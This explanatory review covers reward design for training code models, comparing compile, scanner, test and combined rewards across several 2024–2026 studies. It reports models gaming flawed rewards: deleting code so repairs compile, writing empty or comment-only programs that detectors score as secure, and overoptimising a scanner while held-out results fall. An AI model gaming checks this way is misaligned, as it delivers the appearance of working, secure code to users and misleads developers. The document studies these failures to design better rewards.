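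The judge makes mistakes. On 100 repairs, its agreement with a panel of five human experts was 0.60, where 1 is perfect, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.59. The judge also supplied the reward for the combined run, so some of the rise to 70.8% could come from the model learning to produce repairs that this judge rates highly. But judge error of that size couldn't plausibly explain a fall from 49.9% to 0.9%.

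In another run, a genuine fix earned 0.1 of the total reward, and the model's code compiled only 33.5% of the time, far below its starting rate. This result is hard to interpret because the reward ranks the possible outcomes in the same order as the 0.5 version, so the two should produce similar results. Unstable training seems the most likely explanation, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the exact weights.

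Sun and colleagues also tested the model trained with the judge on ordinary programming problems with unit tests. It scored 56.9% on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 Python problems, up from 54.9%. On MBPP, a larger set of simple problems, it scored 64.8%, up from 63.8%, but its score fell slightly on a stricter version of MBPP. A 0.5-billion-parameter model gained about 16 points on each benchmark, which brought it within half a point of the trained model three times its size. That would be a lot of transfer from repairing compile errors, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

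### Separating the parse reward from the tests

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how the compile term affects test results. They trained two 7-billion-parameter diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, to write Python. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. For training, they used a variant of GRPO with ten samples per prompt.

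They compared several rewards, alone and in combination. The weakest requires only that the output contain code that can be extracted automatically. The parse reward requires that code to be grammatical, which for Python is nearly the same as requiring it to compile. A third reward is the score from Pylint, a static analyzer that checks for problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and poor style. The last is the share of unit tests that the generated code passes. The table gives the percentage of problems on which all three of a model's sampled programs passed every test. LiveCodeBench is the hardest of the benchmarks they used.

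| Reward in training | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractable code | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Parses | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Extractable code + tests | 48.0 | 8.9 | 68.5 | 8.7 |
| Extractable code + parses + tests | 53.0 | 10.7 | 67.1 | 9.3 |

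The parse reward had no consistent effect in these results. The last two rows differ only in the parse term, and adding it raised three of the four scores, by 5.0, 1.8 and 0.6 points, and lowered the fourth by 1.4. On MBPP it lowered both models' scores slightly. With parsing as the only reward, DiffuCoder scored half as high on LiveCodeBench as it did with tests, while Dream-Coder scored twice as high.

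The results come from a single random seed, and the comparison has no scores from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether any of these rewards improved the model. DiffuCoder scored 67.1 on HumanEval with the Pylint reward and 53.9 with the test reward, a gap that Ouyang and colleagues emphasise. It scored 65.2, only about three problems fewer than with Pylint, when it was rewarded merely for producing some code, regardless of quality. Pylint may have taught the model very little, and the run with tests may have gone badly by chance.

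Their training curves are easier to interpret. The rewards for extractable and grammatical code rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum, while the test reward stayed low and noisy. The total reward rose mostly because of those two easier rewards. Ouyang and colleagues warn that such rewards can dominate a combined reward.

GRPO limits this to some extent, because a reward that every sample in a group earns cancels out. But on a hard prompt, all ten samples may fail every test. If one of them also fails to parse, the whole difference in reward comes from parsing, and the update makes the other nine wrong samples more likely.

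### Where the benefit ends

These experiments show that rewarding compilation effectively teaches a model to write code that compiles, especially when the starting model often fails to. None of them shows that this reward alone makes a model's programs work more often, and the C++ experiment shows that it can nearly eliminate working repairs.

There is also less to gain from rewarding compilation as models improve. Dou and colleagues sorted the failures on their programming problems and found that crashes and failed tests were more common than compile errors for every model they examined. StepCoder reduced compile errors further, so an even larger share of the remaining failures were ones a compiler can't detect. A compiler can't detect most security flaws either, and a compile reward would give `find_user` full marks despite its SQL injection.

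*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on execution wherever possible and using signals such as similarity to a reference solution only to guide the model towards passing the tests. It counts both compiler and unit test feedback as execution feedback. The C++ results are a good reason to separate the two, since a model can get a program to compile by removing the code that a test would run.

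How much a compile reward covers also depends on the language. An undefined name is a compile error in Java but usually only a runtime error in Python, so a Java program must meet a higher standard to reach the lowest step of the graded scale. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides software that compiles and tests programs in eight languages, including Java and TypeScript, which makes it easier to train with stricter compilers. Adding a type checker such as mypy to the reward gives Python part of the same benefit, and Rust's compiler goes further by rejecting many kinds of unsafe memory use. A stricter compiler rules out more bugs, but a model can still pass by deleting the rejected code.

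## Safety-only, function-only and combined rewards compared

Compilation is a weak check, and a stricter one might affect correctness differently. Yao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) tested this by training the same model with a stricter check alone, with unit tests alone, and with both. They used their system, REAL, to train the 0.5B, 3B and 7B parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, an open code model.

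### How REAL scores a program

REAL's security detector looks for user input that reaches a dangerous call, as `name` reaches `execute` in `find_user`. It first rewrites the program to assign each variable only once. If the original assigns to `query` twice, the rewritten version has two variables, so the detector can identify which value reaches the database.

The analysis takes the order of statements into account, so it can detect when a program cleans a value before using it. But it doesn't distinguish between calls to the same function, so a helper function that receives fixed text in one place and user input in another would look unsafe in both. Yao and colleagues found this precise enough for short, self-contained programs. They wrote their own detector partly because CodeQL had worked unexpectedly badly on one of their benchmarks.

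For maintainability they used mypy. With either tool, the quality score is 1 if the tool reports nothing and 0 if it reports anything at all, so one missing annotation costs as much as a dozen type errors. The combined reward is a weighted sum:

```
reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function
```

The function score is the share of unit tests that the program passes. A program that has a syntax error or crashes gets −1 instead. Yao and colleagues say they average the two scores, so α = 0.5.

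Any weighted sum gives some reward to a clean function that runs but does nothing useful. Here that reward is 0.5, slightly more than the 0.45 given to a flagged program that passes nine out of ten tests.

Yao and colleagues trained with PPO and a KL penalty of weight 0.001. The C++ repair experiment used the same weight, and the penalty did not stop the model from deleting code.

### Empty programs in the early runs

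In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded quality alone on PurpleLlama, a security benchmark that doesn't test whether programs work. The model learned to write empty code or nothing but comments, which get full marks from the detector, so they added unit tests to the reward.

They don't report how often this happened or in which models. The episode shows that a safety-only reward can lead to trivial programs in practice, but it gives little evidence of how likely that is. Their later, controlled comparison is more informative because it measures correctness under each reward.

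### What the safety-only reward did to correctness

The comparison used three sets of Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks, which cover 17 CWE types. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all database queries, which GPT-4.1 produced by varying programs the researchers wrote by hand. APPS+ has 2,038 training tasks and 519 test tasks, all algorithmic problems from APPS. The security detector supplied the quality score for SecCodePLT+ and SafeSQL. Mypy supplied it for APPS+, so "safety-only" there means rewarding maintainability alone.

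The preprint of May 2025 gives the results. This table shows the percentage of test tasks on which the model's program passed all the functional tests:

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Safety-only | Function-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 12.8 | 7.3 | 73.2 | 58.5 |
| | 3B | 28.1 | 15.9 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| | 7B | 29.9 | 34.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 41.2 | 35.3 | 77.7 | 76.5 |
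| | 3B | 60.0 | 55.3 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| | 7B | 64.7 | 63.5 | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 19.7 | 4.4 | 25.1 | 30.6 |
| | 3B | 49.9 | 46.6 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| | 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The safety-only reward lowered correctness in eight of the nine cases. The 0.5B model lost more than three quarters of its working programs on APPS+, and the 3B model lost over 40% of them on SecCodePLT+. In this family of models, the loss was small or absent at the largest size. The 7B model lost one task out of 85 on SafeSQL and gained seven out of 164 on SecCodePLT+, though that gain could easily be chance.

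On APPS+, training the 3B and 7B models with the mypy check did little harm to correctness. The share of the 3B model's programs that passed mypy rose from 14% to 94%, while its functional pass rate fell by only about three points. Many of the original warnings may have been about missing annotations, which a model can add without changing what the program does. A check of this kind is much less likely to hurt correctness than one that forces the model to solve the problem another way. Prompting the untrained 3B model to write maintainable code had a much smaller effect, as it then passed mypy on only 19% of the tasks.

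The SafeSQL runs and the larger APPS+ runs cannot have collapsed into trivial programs, because about half or more of their programs worked, except with the smallest model on SafeSQL, where 35% did. The penalty for code that doesn't run may have helped prevent a collapse. Yao and colleagues kept the rest of the training pipeline unchanged when they removed the function score, which suggests that the penalty still applied. If so, these runs rewarded slightly more than safety, and an empty file could have earned −1 because the tests would have had no function to call. An empty file would not have raised this error on PurpleLlama, which has no functional tests.

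### Comparison with conditioning

Dividing the starting model's joint pass rate by its quality pass rate gives a rough estimate of how often it would be correct if conditioned on passing. For the 3B model on SafeSQL, that estimate was 59%, and training gave 55%. The table makes the same comparison for all nine cases:

| Benchmark | Correct after safety-only training | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
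| SecCodePLT+ | Estimate from conditioning | 10% | 33% | 28% |
| | Observed | 7.3% | 15.9% | 34.2% |
| SafeSQL | Estimate from conditioning | 37% | 59% | 67% |
| | Observed | 35.3% | 55.3% | 63.5% |
| APPS+ | Estimate from conditioning | 23% | 70% | 68% |
| | Observed | 4.4% | 46.6% | 56.5% |

The observed figures are within four percentage points (about three tasks) of the estimates on SafeSQL, but 12 to 23 points below them on APPS+. The APPS+ gap does not by itself show that training did something worse than conditioning, because pooling all the tasks can make the estimate far too high.

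Suppose the model is correct 90% of the time and clean 25% of the time on half of the tasks, and correct 10% of the time and clean 3% of the time on the other half. Suppose also that, within each task, correct programs are no more likely to be clean than wrong ones. Conditioning on clean programs within each task then leaves average correctness at 50%, but the pooled estimate gives 81% because most of the clean programs come from the easier tasks. The averages in this invented example are close to the 3B model's real rates on APPS+, which were 50% correct and 14% clean. The shortfalls at 3B and 7B may therefore come largely from the estimate.

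The joint pass rate is a firmer test, because exact conditioning can't lower it on any single task or across the pooled tasks. On APPS+, the 0.5B model wrote 113 clean programs before training, of which 26 worked. After safety-only training it wrote 518 clean programs, of which 23 worked. A drop of three could be chance, but conditioning should have raised the number well above 26 unless the model's working clean programs came only from tasks where it nearly always wrote clean code. Training appears to have taught this model to write clean programs that don't do the task. On the same problems, the 3B model wrote 73 clean programs before training, of which 51 worked, and 487 afterward, of which 230 worked.

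These figures also come from new tasks, and the conditioning formula doesn't account for habits carried over from the training tasks. Those habits could be why the 7B model beat the estimate on SecCodePLT+, although that difference of about ten tasks is again small enough to treat with caution.

### What happens to safety when only tests count

Yao and colleagues also measured the opposite problem. This table shows the percentage of programs that passed the quality check, which is the detector on the first two benchmarks and mypy on APPS+:

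| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Safety-only | Function-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 36.0 | 92.7 | 14.0 | 79.9 |
| | 3B | 33.5 | 90.2 | 28.1 | 84.8 |
| | 7B | 39.0 | 83.5 | 34.8 | 82.9 |
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 54.1 | 100 | 4.7 | 89.4 |
| | 3B | 45.9 | 100 | 8.2 | 100 |
| | 7B | 88.2 | 100 | 5.9 | 100 |
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 21.8 | 99.8 | 17.3 | 95.6 |
| | 3B | 14.1 | 93.8 | 14.6 | 92.7 |
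| | 7B | 15.8 | 94.4 | 15.0 | 92.3 |

The function-only reward cut the 7B model's safety on SafeSQL from 88.2% to 5.9%, a much larger loss than the safety-only reward caused in any model's correctness. Before training, 55 of the model's 85 programs worked, and 50 of those passed the detector. After training, 74 worked but only 3 of those passed, so the loss can't be the result of counting only working programs.

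The model's safe programs usually passed the functional tests, so it isn't obvious why training with those tests alone would lead it to abandon placeholders. One possible explanation is that pasting values into the query is simpler and works on nearly every SafeSQL task, so the training reinforced it everywhere. Yao and colleagues don't investigate this. Whatever the cause, a developer who rewards only function can't assume that safety will stay at its starting level.

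This loss also varies by model size and benchmark. On SecCodePLT+, the function-only reward cut the 0.5B model's safety by more than half, but the 7B model's by only four points. On APPS+, it hardly changed the mypy pass rates of the two larger models. SafeSQL may be an extreme case because all of its tasks are open to the same flaw, so one unsafe coding pattern affects almost every program.

### The combined reward

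The joint pass rates show what the combined reward adds:

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Safety-only | Function-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 3.7 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 39.6 |
| | 3B | 11.0 | 12.2 | 20.7 | 60.4 |
| | 7B | 11.0 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 61.6 |
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 20.0 | 35.3 | 2.4 | 69.4 |
| | 3B | 27.1 | 55.3 | 5.9 | 84.7 |
| | 7B | 58.8 | 63.5 | 3.5 | 85.9 |
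| APPS+ | 0.5B | 5.0 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 29.1 |
| | 3B | 9.8 | 44.3 | 11.4 | 52.4 |
| | 7B | 10.8 | 54.1 | 12.1 | 62.0 |

The combined reward had the highest joint rate in all nine cases, often by a wide margin. On SecCodePLT+, its joint rate was roughly double that of the better single reward at 7B and nearly triple at 3B. On APPS+, it beat the safety-only reward by only about eight points for the larger models, which had lost little correctness under safety-only training.

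With the combined reward, the 3B and 7B models had functional pass rates at most three points below those of the function-only models. The 0.5B model lost more on SecCodePLT+, where its functional pass rate was 15 points lower than with the function-only reward and its safety rate was 13 points lower than with the safety-only reward. A small model may not have the capacity to learn both at once, though on APPS+ the 0.5B model was more often correct with the combined reward than with tests alone.

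Safety was also easier to learn. Yao and colleagues found that the quality reward levelled off earlier in training than the test reward. They show the 0.5B model's program for one SafeSQL task at three stages of training. At first the program pastes the user's values into the query and joins two price conditions with AND where the task calls for OR. Later it uses placeholders, but the logic is still wrong. By the end the logic is right, and the program also converts the prices to numbers before using them. This is a single example, but it shows that a quick gain in safety doesn't have to stop a model from learning the task.

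Some of the gain in correctness probably comes from learning the benchmark's conventions. Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the benchmark's reference solutions. On SecCodePLT+ this raised the 0.5B model's functional pass rate from 13% to 87%, about the same as for the 7B model. It's hard to believe that 655 examples turned such a small model into a strong programmer. More likely, the test tasks closely resemble the training tasks, and many of the original failures came from a misunderstanding of what the tests expected. Fine-tuning also beat the combined reward on the joint rate for the 0.5B model, 46% to 40%, but it was well behind for the larger models. It needs a safe solution to imitate for every training task, which REAL does not. (SafeCoder and SVEN, two earlier methods that fine-tune models on secure code, had lower joint rates than the combined reward on both security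 benchmarks.)

### Detector rewards against safety tests

SecCodePLT+ and SafeSQL also include safety unit tests, which run the program and check for unsafe behaviour. Yao and colleagues replaced the detector with these tests as the quality score and kept the functional tests. Models trained with the detector did better on every measure. At 7B, their joint rate was 61.6% on SecCodePLT+ and 85.9% on SafeSQL, compared with 31.7% and 76.5% for models trained with the safety tests.

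This comparison strongly favours the detector, because the detector's output also determined which programs counted as safe. A model trained on the safety tests could write secure code that the detector flags, especially since the detector errs towards warnings. If a model trained on the detector learned to exploit the detector's blind spots, the final score wouldn't show it.

The functional pass rates don't have this problem, and they are also higher for the models trained with the detector. The gap was 9 to 13 points on SecCodePLT+. On SafeSQL it was 31 points for the 0.5B model but only one or two points for the others. The detector may therefore be an easier signal to learn from, possibly because it gives the same result for the same pattern in every task, while safety tests differ from task to task.

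### A rerun with a different grader

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, trained 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with REAL's combined reward and graded the results with the benchmark's own tests. They built on REAL's code and used the same SecCodePLT+ tasks, but trained with GRPO instead of PPO and repeated each run with three random seeds. A program counted as a success only if it passed both the functional and safety tests. No part of the reward, including the detector, had access to the tests for these tasks.

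On this measure, the 7B model reached 57.1%, not far below the 61.6% that Yao and colleagues reported with their detector as the judge. The 3B model reached only 38.8%, compared with their 60.4%, and its score on the held-out tasks eventually fell while its training reward kept rising. The change of algorithm could account for part of the gap, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the detector inflates the scores of models trained with it. But at 7B, most of REAL's result held when both the algorithm and the grader changed.

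Le and colleagues interpret the decline at 3B as overoptimisation, in which a model keeps improving its score on a flawed signal without improving what the signal is meant to measure. Another possibility is that the model memorised its training tasks, since it went through all 655 of them 50 times. Memorisation is less likely to be the whole explanation, however, because Le and colleagues' own reward kept the 3B model's held-out performance higher, at 49.3%, with the same tasks and settings.

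That reward, called FALCON, replaces the detector with attack scripts that another language model writes in advance. The security score is 0 if any script causes a violation, as defined by a fixed rule, and 1 otherwise. The 7B model reached 68.7% with this reward. Averaging FALCON's score with the detector's did better still, at 57.3% for the 3B model and 70.9% for the 7B model. Running the program therefore gave a better signal than the detector here, whereas Yao and colleagues found the reverse with safety tests. The grader may again explain some of this, because FALCON and the benchmark's safety tests both score programs by running them.

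Le and colleagues did not train a model with a safety-only reward, so their results can't be used to check the losses of correctness that Yao and colleagues report in the original comparison. Yao and colleagues give each loss as a single figure without error bars. The largest losses are too big to be due to chance in the choice of test tasks, but a second training run might still give quite different results.

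### How far the results reach

Using the same detector for training and grading mainly affects the safety and joint figures. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a similar problem with methods that give a model an analyzer's feedback while it writes code. The improvements were much larger when programs only had to be free of analyzer findings than when they had to be both working and secure. Independent audits of scanners are also relevant to how far a clean result can be trusted. The functional pass rates are more reliable because they come from unit tests, so the evidence that safety-only training can reduce correctness doesn't depend on the detector.

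The tasks are also short, with reference solutions averaging 128 tokens on SecCodePLT+, 152 on APPS+ and 203 on SafeSQL, all in Python. In a large project, user input may pass through many functions and files before it reaches a database call. A detector that treats every call to a helper function alike would probably raise more false alarms there, and under this reward each one would take away half of a safe program's possible score.

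The models are also small, and all three come from one family. The safety-only reward did proportionally less damage at 7B than at 0.5B on every benchmark, so there is some reason to expect smaller losses in much larger models. But a more capable model may also be better at finding flaws that a detector misses, and functional tests would not reveal that.

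## Other ways to protect function while rewarding security

REAL's combined reward needs unit tests for every training task. Other researchers have tried less demanding substitutes. Some give higher rewards to programs that stay close to the model's old answer. Others run tests on a separate set of prompts, have a teacher model mark individual tokens, or give partial credit to a program that merely runs.

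### A learned judge instead of a scanner

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, which gets its security score from a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities and uses neither a scanner nor tests in training. The researchers give three reasons for not using static analyzers. Analyzers cover only a fixed set of weaknesses and languages. They are slow, especially CodeQL, and each training step produces thousands of programs to check. Many also need code that compiles, while training tasks often ask for a single function.

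The first reason is the hardest to get around. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) largely solved the speed problem by packing many programs into one request, as if they were files in the same project, which let its analyzer check thousands of programs in under a minute. The need for compilable code is mostly a problem for languages such as C and C++, and REAL's detector worked on short Python programs without requiring compilable code.

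Wu and colleagues' judge is an 8-billion-parameter model. It first learned to imitate GPT-4.1's reasoning on about 37,000 labelled pieces of code. That reasoning covers what the code does, which weaknesses it might have, and whether each one is present. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for correct verdicts.

The training prompts come from similar data. Another model took known vulnerable code, proposed a kind of project it might belong to, and wrote a task likely to produce the same weakness. The resulting 24,000 prompts cover 24 CWE types and five languages. Each prompt comes with its CWE type, and the judge checks only for that weakness. This makes the judge more accurate, but a program that avoids the expected weakness and introduces a different one can still get the full security score.

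On four benchmarks, the judge found 81% of the vulnerable code on average, and 59% of its warnings were correct. It did slightly better overall than GPT-4.1. If half of the code in the benchmarks was vulnerable, the judge also flagged a little over half of the safe code.

Le and colleagues give another reason for caution about judges that only read code. In their tests, GPT-5.2 was right 61% of the time when judging source code and 88% of the time when judging a record of what the program did under attack. They also had a model repair its programs over five rounds using a source-code judge's feedback. The share the judge called secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the share that passed hidden tests for function and security didn't rise.

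### Rewarding closeness to the old answer

To protect function, Wu and colleagues compare each new program with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The length term is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The similarity term compares the two programs' syntax trees, which represent how code is nested, such as a condition inside a loop. It is the share, from 0 to 1, of the old tree's parts that also appear in the new tree, ignoring names. A clean verdict from the judge earns 2, and correct formatting earns 1.

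```
reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)
```

The last term, the interaction, gives a large bonus to a clean program of about the right length, and a larger one if the program keeps the old structure. If a clean program is far too short, the length term is negative, so the interaction becomes a penalty. If the judge flags the program, the interaction is zero and similarity doesn't matter.

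Suppose the starting model wrote a ten-line function that works but has a security flaw. The formula gives these rewards:

| New program | Reward |
|---|---|
| The same function, still flawed | 2 |
| A ten-line fix that keeps 80% of the structure | 7.6 |
| An empty program | −3 |
| Ten lines of comments | 6 |
| A sixteen-line fix that keeps 80% of the structure | −6.2 |
| A sixteen-line version, still flawed | −1 |

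The formula penalises the empty program, as intended. But ten lines of comments get three times the reward of the working function, if comments count as lines and the judge labels them secure. The sixteen-line fix is just over the length limit, so it gets a lower reward than an empty program or an equally long one that still has the flaw. Wu and colleagues expected most fixes to add only a few lines.

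### What happened to function

They trained three models and tested them on two security benchmarks. CWEval runs tests for both function and security. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each program's function from 0 to 5. They also tested SafeCoder and ProSec, which trains a model to prefer fixed programs over vulnerable ones. The table averages the two benchmarks. "Both" is the average function score with insecure programs counted as zero, so it resembles a joint pass rate but gives credit for partly working programs.

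| Model | Measure (%) | Before training | ProSec | SafeCoder | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | Secure | 44.0 | 46.5 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| | Function | 39.4 | 20.7 | 30.9 | 41.8 |
| | Both | 20.0 | 11.6 | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Secure | 47.6 | 43.1 | 44.4 | 55.4 |
| | Function | 52.4 | 23.5 | 37.7 | 51.0 |
| | Both | 28.4 | 13.1 | 19.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Secure | 47.6 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 54.0 |
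| | Function | 57.3 | 37.2 | 40.4 | 56.3 |
| | Both | 32.5 | 20.5 | 20.2 | 35.8 |

SecCoderX made all three models more secure and hardly changed their function scores, while both older methods lowered function in every case. Wu and colleagues report a gain of about 10% on the combined measure relative to the starting score, which is between 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

The gain is smaller on CWEval alone, where tests measured function. The combined measure fell by 0.9 points for CodeLlama and rose by 3.9 and 1.4 points for the two Qwen models. The 7B model's function score fell from 60.2% to 56.1% on CWEval but rose from 54.3% to 56.5% on CyberSecEval, where Gemini graded function. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of Gemini's grades by hand and found the vast majority correct, but a grader that only reads the code could easily miss small errors.

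All three models solved more ordinary programming problems on the first attempt. The 7B model's score rose from 79.9% to 82.7% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. But the chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts fell in three of six comparisons. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model produce its better answers more often.

### Does similarity block needed redesigns?

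Some flaws need more than a small patch. For example, if a web application checks permissions only in the user's browser, the check has to move to the server. A reward for similarity favours the fix closest to the old program, even if a redesign would be safer. When every sample in a group is clean and of acceptable length, their rewards differ only by similarity and formatting, so GRPO pushes the model towards the old structure.

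Wu and colleagues removed each part of the reward in turn and retrained the 7B model. The table gives the change in percentage points from the full reward:

| Part removed | Secure | Function | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | −5.95 | +3.38 | −2.61 |
| Length | −5.73 | +0.82 | −2.30 |
| Syntax-tree similarity | +1.97 | −5.55 | +0.54 |
| Format | +1.39 | −1.67 | +0.61 |

Removing similarity from the reward lowered the function score by 5.55 points and raised the security score by 1.97 points. The security gain is consistent with the objection, and Wu and colleagues accept that trying different structures may help a model find fixes, but the gain is too small to be strong evidence. Removing the judge's verdict left a reward for only length and format, yet the model's function score ended about 2.4 points higher than before training. If chance can produce that increase, it could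 also produce the 1.97-point gain in security.

Without the similarity term, the model scored slightly higher on the combined measure (last column). Its function score fell only because fewer of its insecure programs worked. The similarity term therefore helps a user who would repair insecure code by hand, but these results show no benefit for a user who would reject such code.

Wu and colleagues included the length term partly to discourage empty programs, but removing it reduced security and left function about the same. They suggest that the term helps by keeping the model's search close to the old answer, where small fixes are easier to find. The similarity term alone may have been enough to prevent empty programs.

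The ablation doesn't show what would happen on tasks that require a redesign, because its results don't separate them out. Giving a model more freedom to restructure code also carries a risk. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) studied models that repeatedly revised a program, with no training involved. In one case, a user asked for simpler code, and the model deleted the input-checking function from a program meant to resist SQL injection. The scanner could not detect the loss. The paper suggests that a clean scan may encourage larger rewrites that weaken such defences. A similarity term would discourage this kind of deletion, but it could also preserve a bad design.

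### Tests on some prompts and a scanner on others

PurpCode scores function and security on different prompts. Liu and colleagues first taught the model security rules by fine-tuning it on worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on four kinds of prompt. About 78,000 prompts tended to produce vulnerable code, and Amazon's CodeGuru scanner checked the answers for problems of medium or higher severity. Another 46,000 were ordinary programming tasks with unit tests. Language models graded the answers to the rest, which were 8,000 requests for help with cyberattacks and 11,000 harmless security questions.

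Each answer originally earned 1 if it passed its prompt's check and 0 otherwise. The model then learned that an answer with no code always counted as secure. Liu and colleagues changed the reward on the security prompts so that only secure code earned 1. A refusal earned 0.8, because some of these prompts should be refused and refusing is better than writing vulnerable code.

Under this reward, a refusal still earns more on average than an attempt if the model's chance of writing code that passes CodeGuru is below 80%. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model's code passed on 65% of CyberSecEval tasks, so a reward like this would initially have favoured refusals on many similar prompts.

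The trained model didn't refuse more, however. On 589 harmless coding requests that mention security, the share of answers that didn't refuse and passed CodeGuru rose from 84% to 97%. The harmless security questions in training probably helped, because refusing them earned no reward. Liu and colleagues didn't test the model without them.

A function that does nothing also earns 1 on a security prompt, because it is code and has no flaws. Only the programming tasks reward working code, so the method relies on the model carrying that habit over to the security prompts. The 14B model's results are consistent with this, but the evidence is thin:

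| Benchmark (%) | Before training | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode, rules only | PurpCode, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLMSec (secure) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CWEval, Python (works and secure) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MBPP+ | 68.5 | 59.0 | 70.9 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

Performance on ordinary programming changed little. On CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL to grade security alone, the full method raised the score by almost 59 points. That gain is impressive because the training reward came from a scanner other than CodeQL. But on CWEval, which requires the same program to work and be secure, the score rose by only four points, and reinforcement learning did not improve it beyond the rules stage. All the CWEval scores are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 tasks, so the whole improvement could come from a single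 task.

Other groups' tests of PurpCode were less favourable. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found that only 30.9% of PurpCode's programs on CWEval both worked and were secure. Of the programs that worked, 64.1% were secure, which implies that about half of all the programs worked. *SecPI* has no score for the same model before PurpCode training, so the result doesn't show how much the training helped or hurt. CWEval also covers several languages, while PurpCode's security training focused on Python.

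SafeCoder is an example of how safety scores can mislead. It did almost as well as PurpCode on CodeLMSec, but its CWEval score fell by more than half. Liu and colleagues found that it answered only 26% of harmless requests that resembled cyberattacks, down from 90%, and concluded that much of its apparent safety came from refusing requests.

ProSec did much better in Liu and colleagues' tests than in Wu and colleagues' tests. It slightly raised the 14B model's HumanEval+ score in the former, but a 7B model's score fell from 79.9% to 59.5% in the latter. Wu and colleagues used ProSec data prepared for CodeLlama, which may not have suited their model, while Liu and colleagues had help from one of ProSec's developers. How much function a model loses in security training therefore depends heavily on the model and data, and one group's test of another group's method is weak evidence of how well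 that method can perform.

### Rewarding individual tokens

A single missing check can make a long program unsafe, but an ordinary reward gives one score to the whole program. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual tokens to try to show the model which parts matter. Its data system, Vul2Safe, uses another model to repair real vulnerable code and turns the results into training tasks. Its training method, SRCode, first fine-tunes a model to detect and repair flaws, then uses PPO to train it to write secure code.

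During PPO, a teacher model reads each program and marks the tokens that make it secure, such as those in a bounds check. Each marked token receives a fixed bonus. If the teacher also finds a vulnerability, it sets a penalty based on the number and severity of the flaws, and the training program spreads the penalty evenly over all the tokens. A separate reward model adds another score.

Neither of the teacher's terms depends on whether the program works. An empty program has no tokens to mark and no flaws to penalise, so both terms are zero. The bonus also grows with the number of marked tokens, so a program that repeats a bounds check earns twice the bonus if the teacher marks both copies. The reward may therefore encourage unnecessary defensive code.

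Quan and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The table gives the share of C and C++ programs on CWEval that both worked and were secure:

| Training | Works and secure |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary PPO | 30.8% |
| PPO with token rewards only | 34.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% |

Adding token rewards to fine-tuning and ordinary PPO raised the score by 7.7 points. Without token rewards, PPO slightly lowered the score that fine-tuning had reached. The percentages are consistent with a set of 52 tasks, so 7.7 points would be about four tasks. The improvement is promising but needs to be tested on more tasks.

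The training didn't reduce function on ordinary tasks. Three trained models matched or beat their starting scores on harder versions of HumanEval and MBPP, with the largest gain from 65.9% to 69.5%. Quan and colleagues don't separate function from security in their CWEval results, so a larger gain in security could hide a small loss of function on security tasks. They acknowledge that the teacher's knowledge of security limits the training. If the teacher consistently marks a useless check as protective, the model learns to write it.

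### A perfect scanner score with almost no working code

In the SecureCodeRL pilot, Bandit flagged nothing even though only one program passed any test, which shows that a clean scan can mean very little. Sijwali and Saha compared four versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Only 60% of the best version's programs were valid Python, and for another version the figure was 15%.

Their reward is 0.6 times the function score plus 0.4 times the security score. A program that didn't parse still got the full 0.4 for security, because Bandit reported no problems with it. The average reward was about 0.40 for every version, so nearly all of it came from the scanner. (The partial credit for programs that parse should have raised these averages, but the published figures seem to count only the tests passed.)

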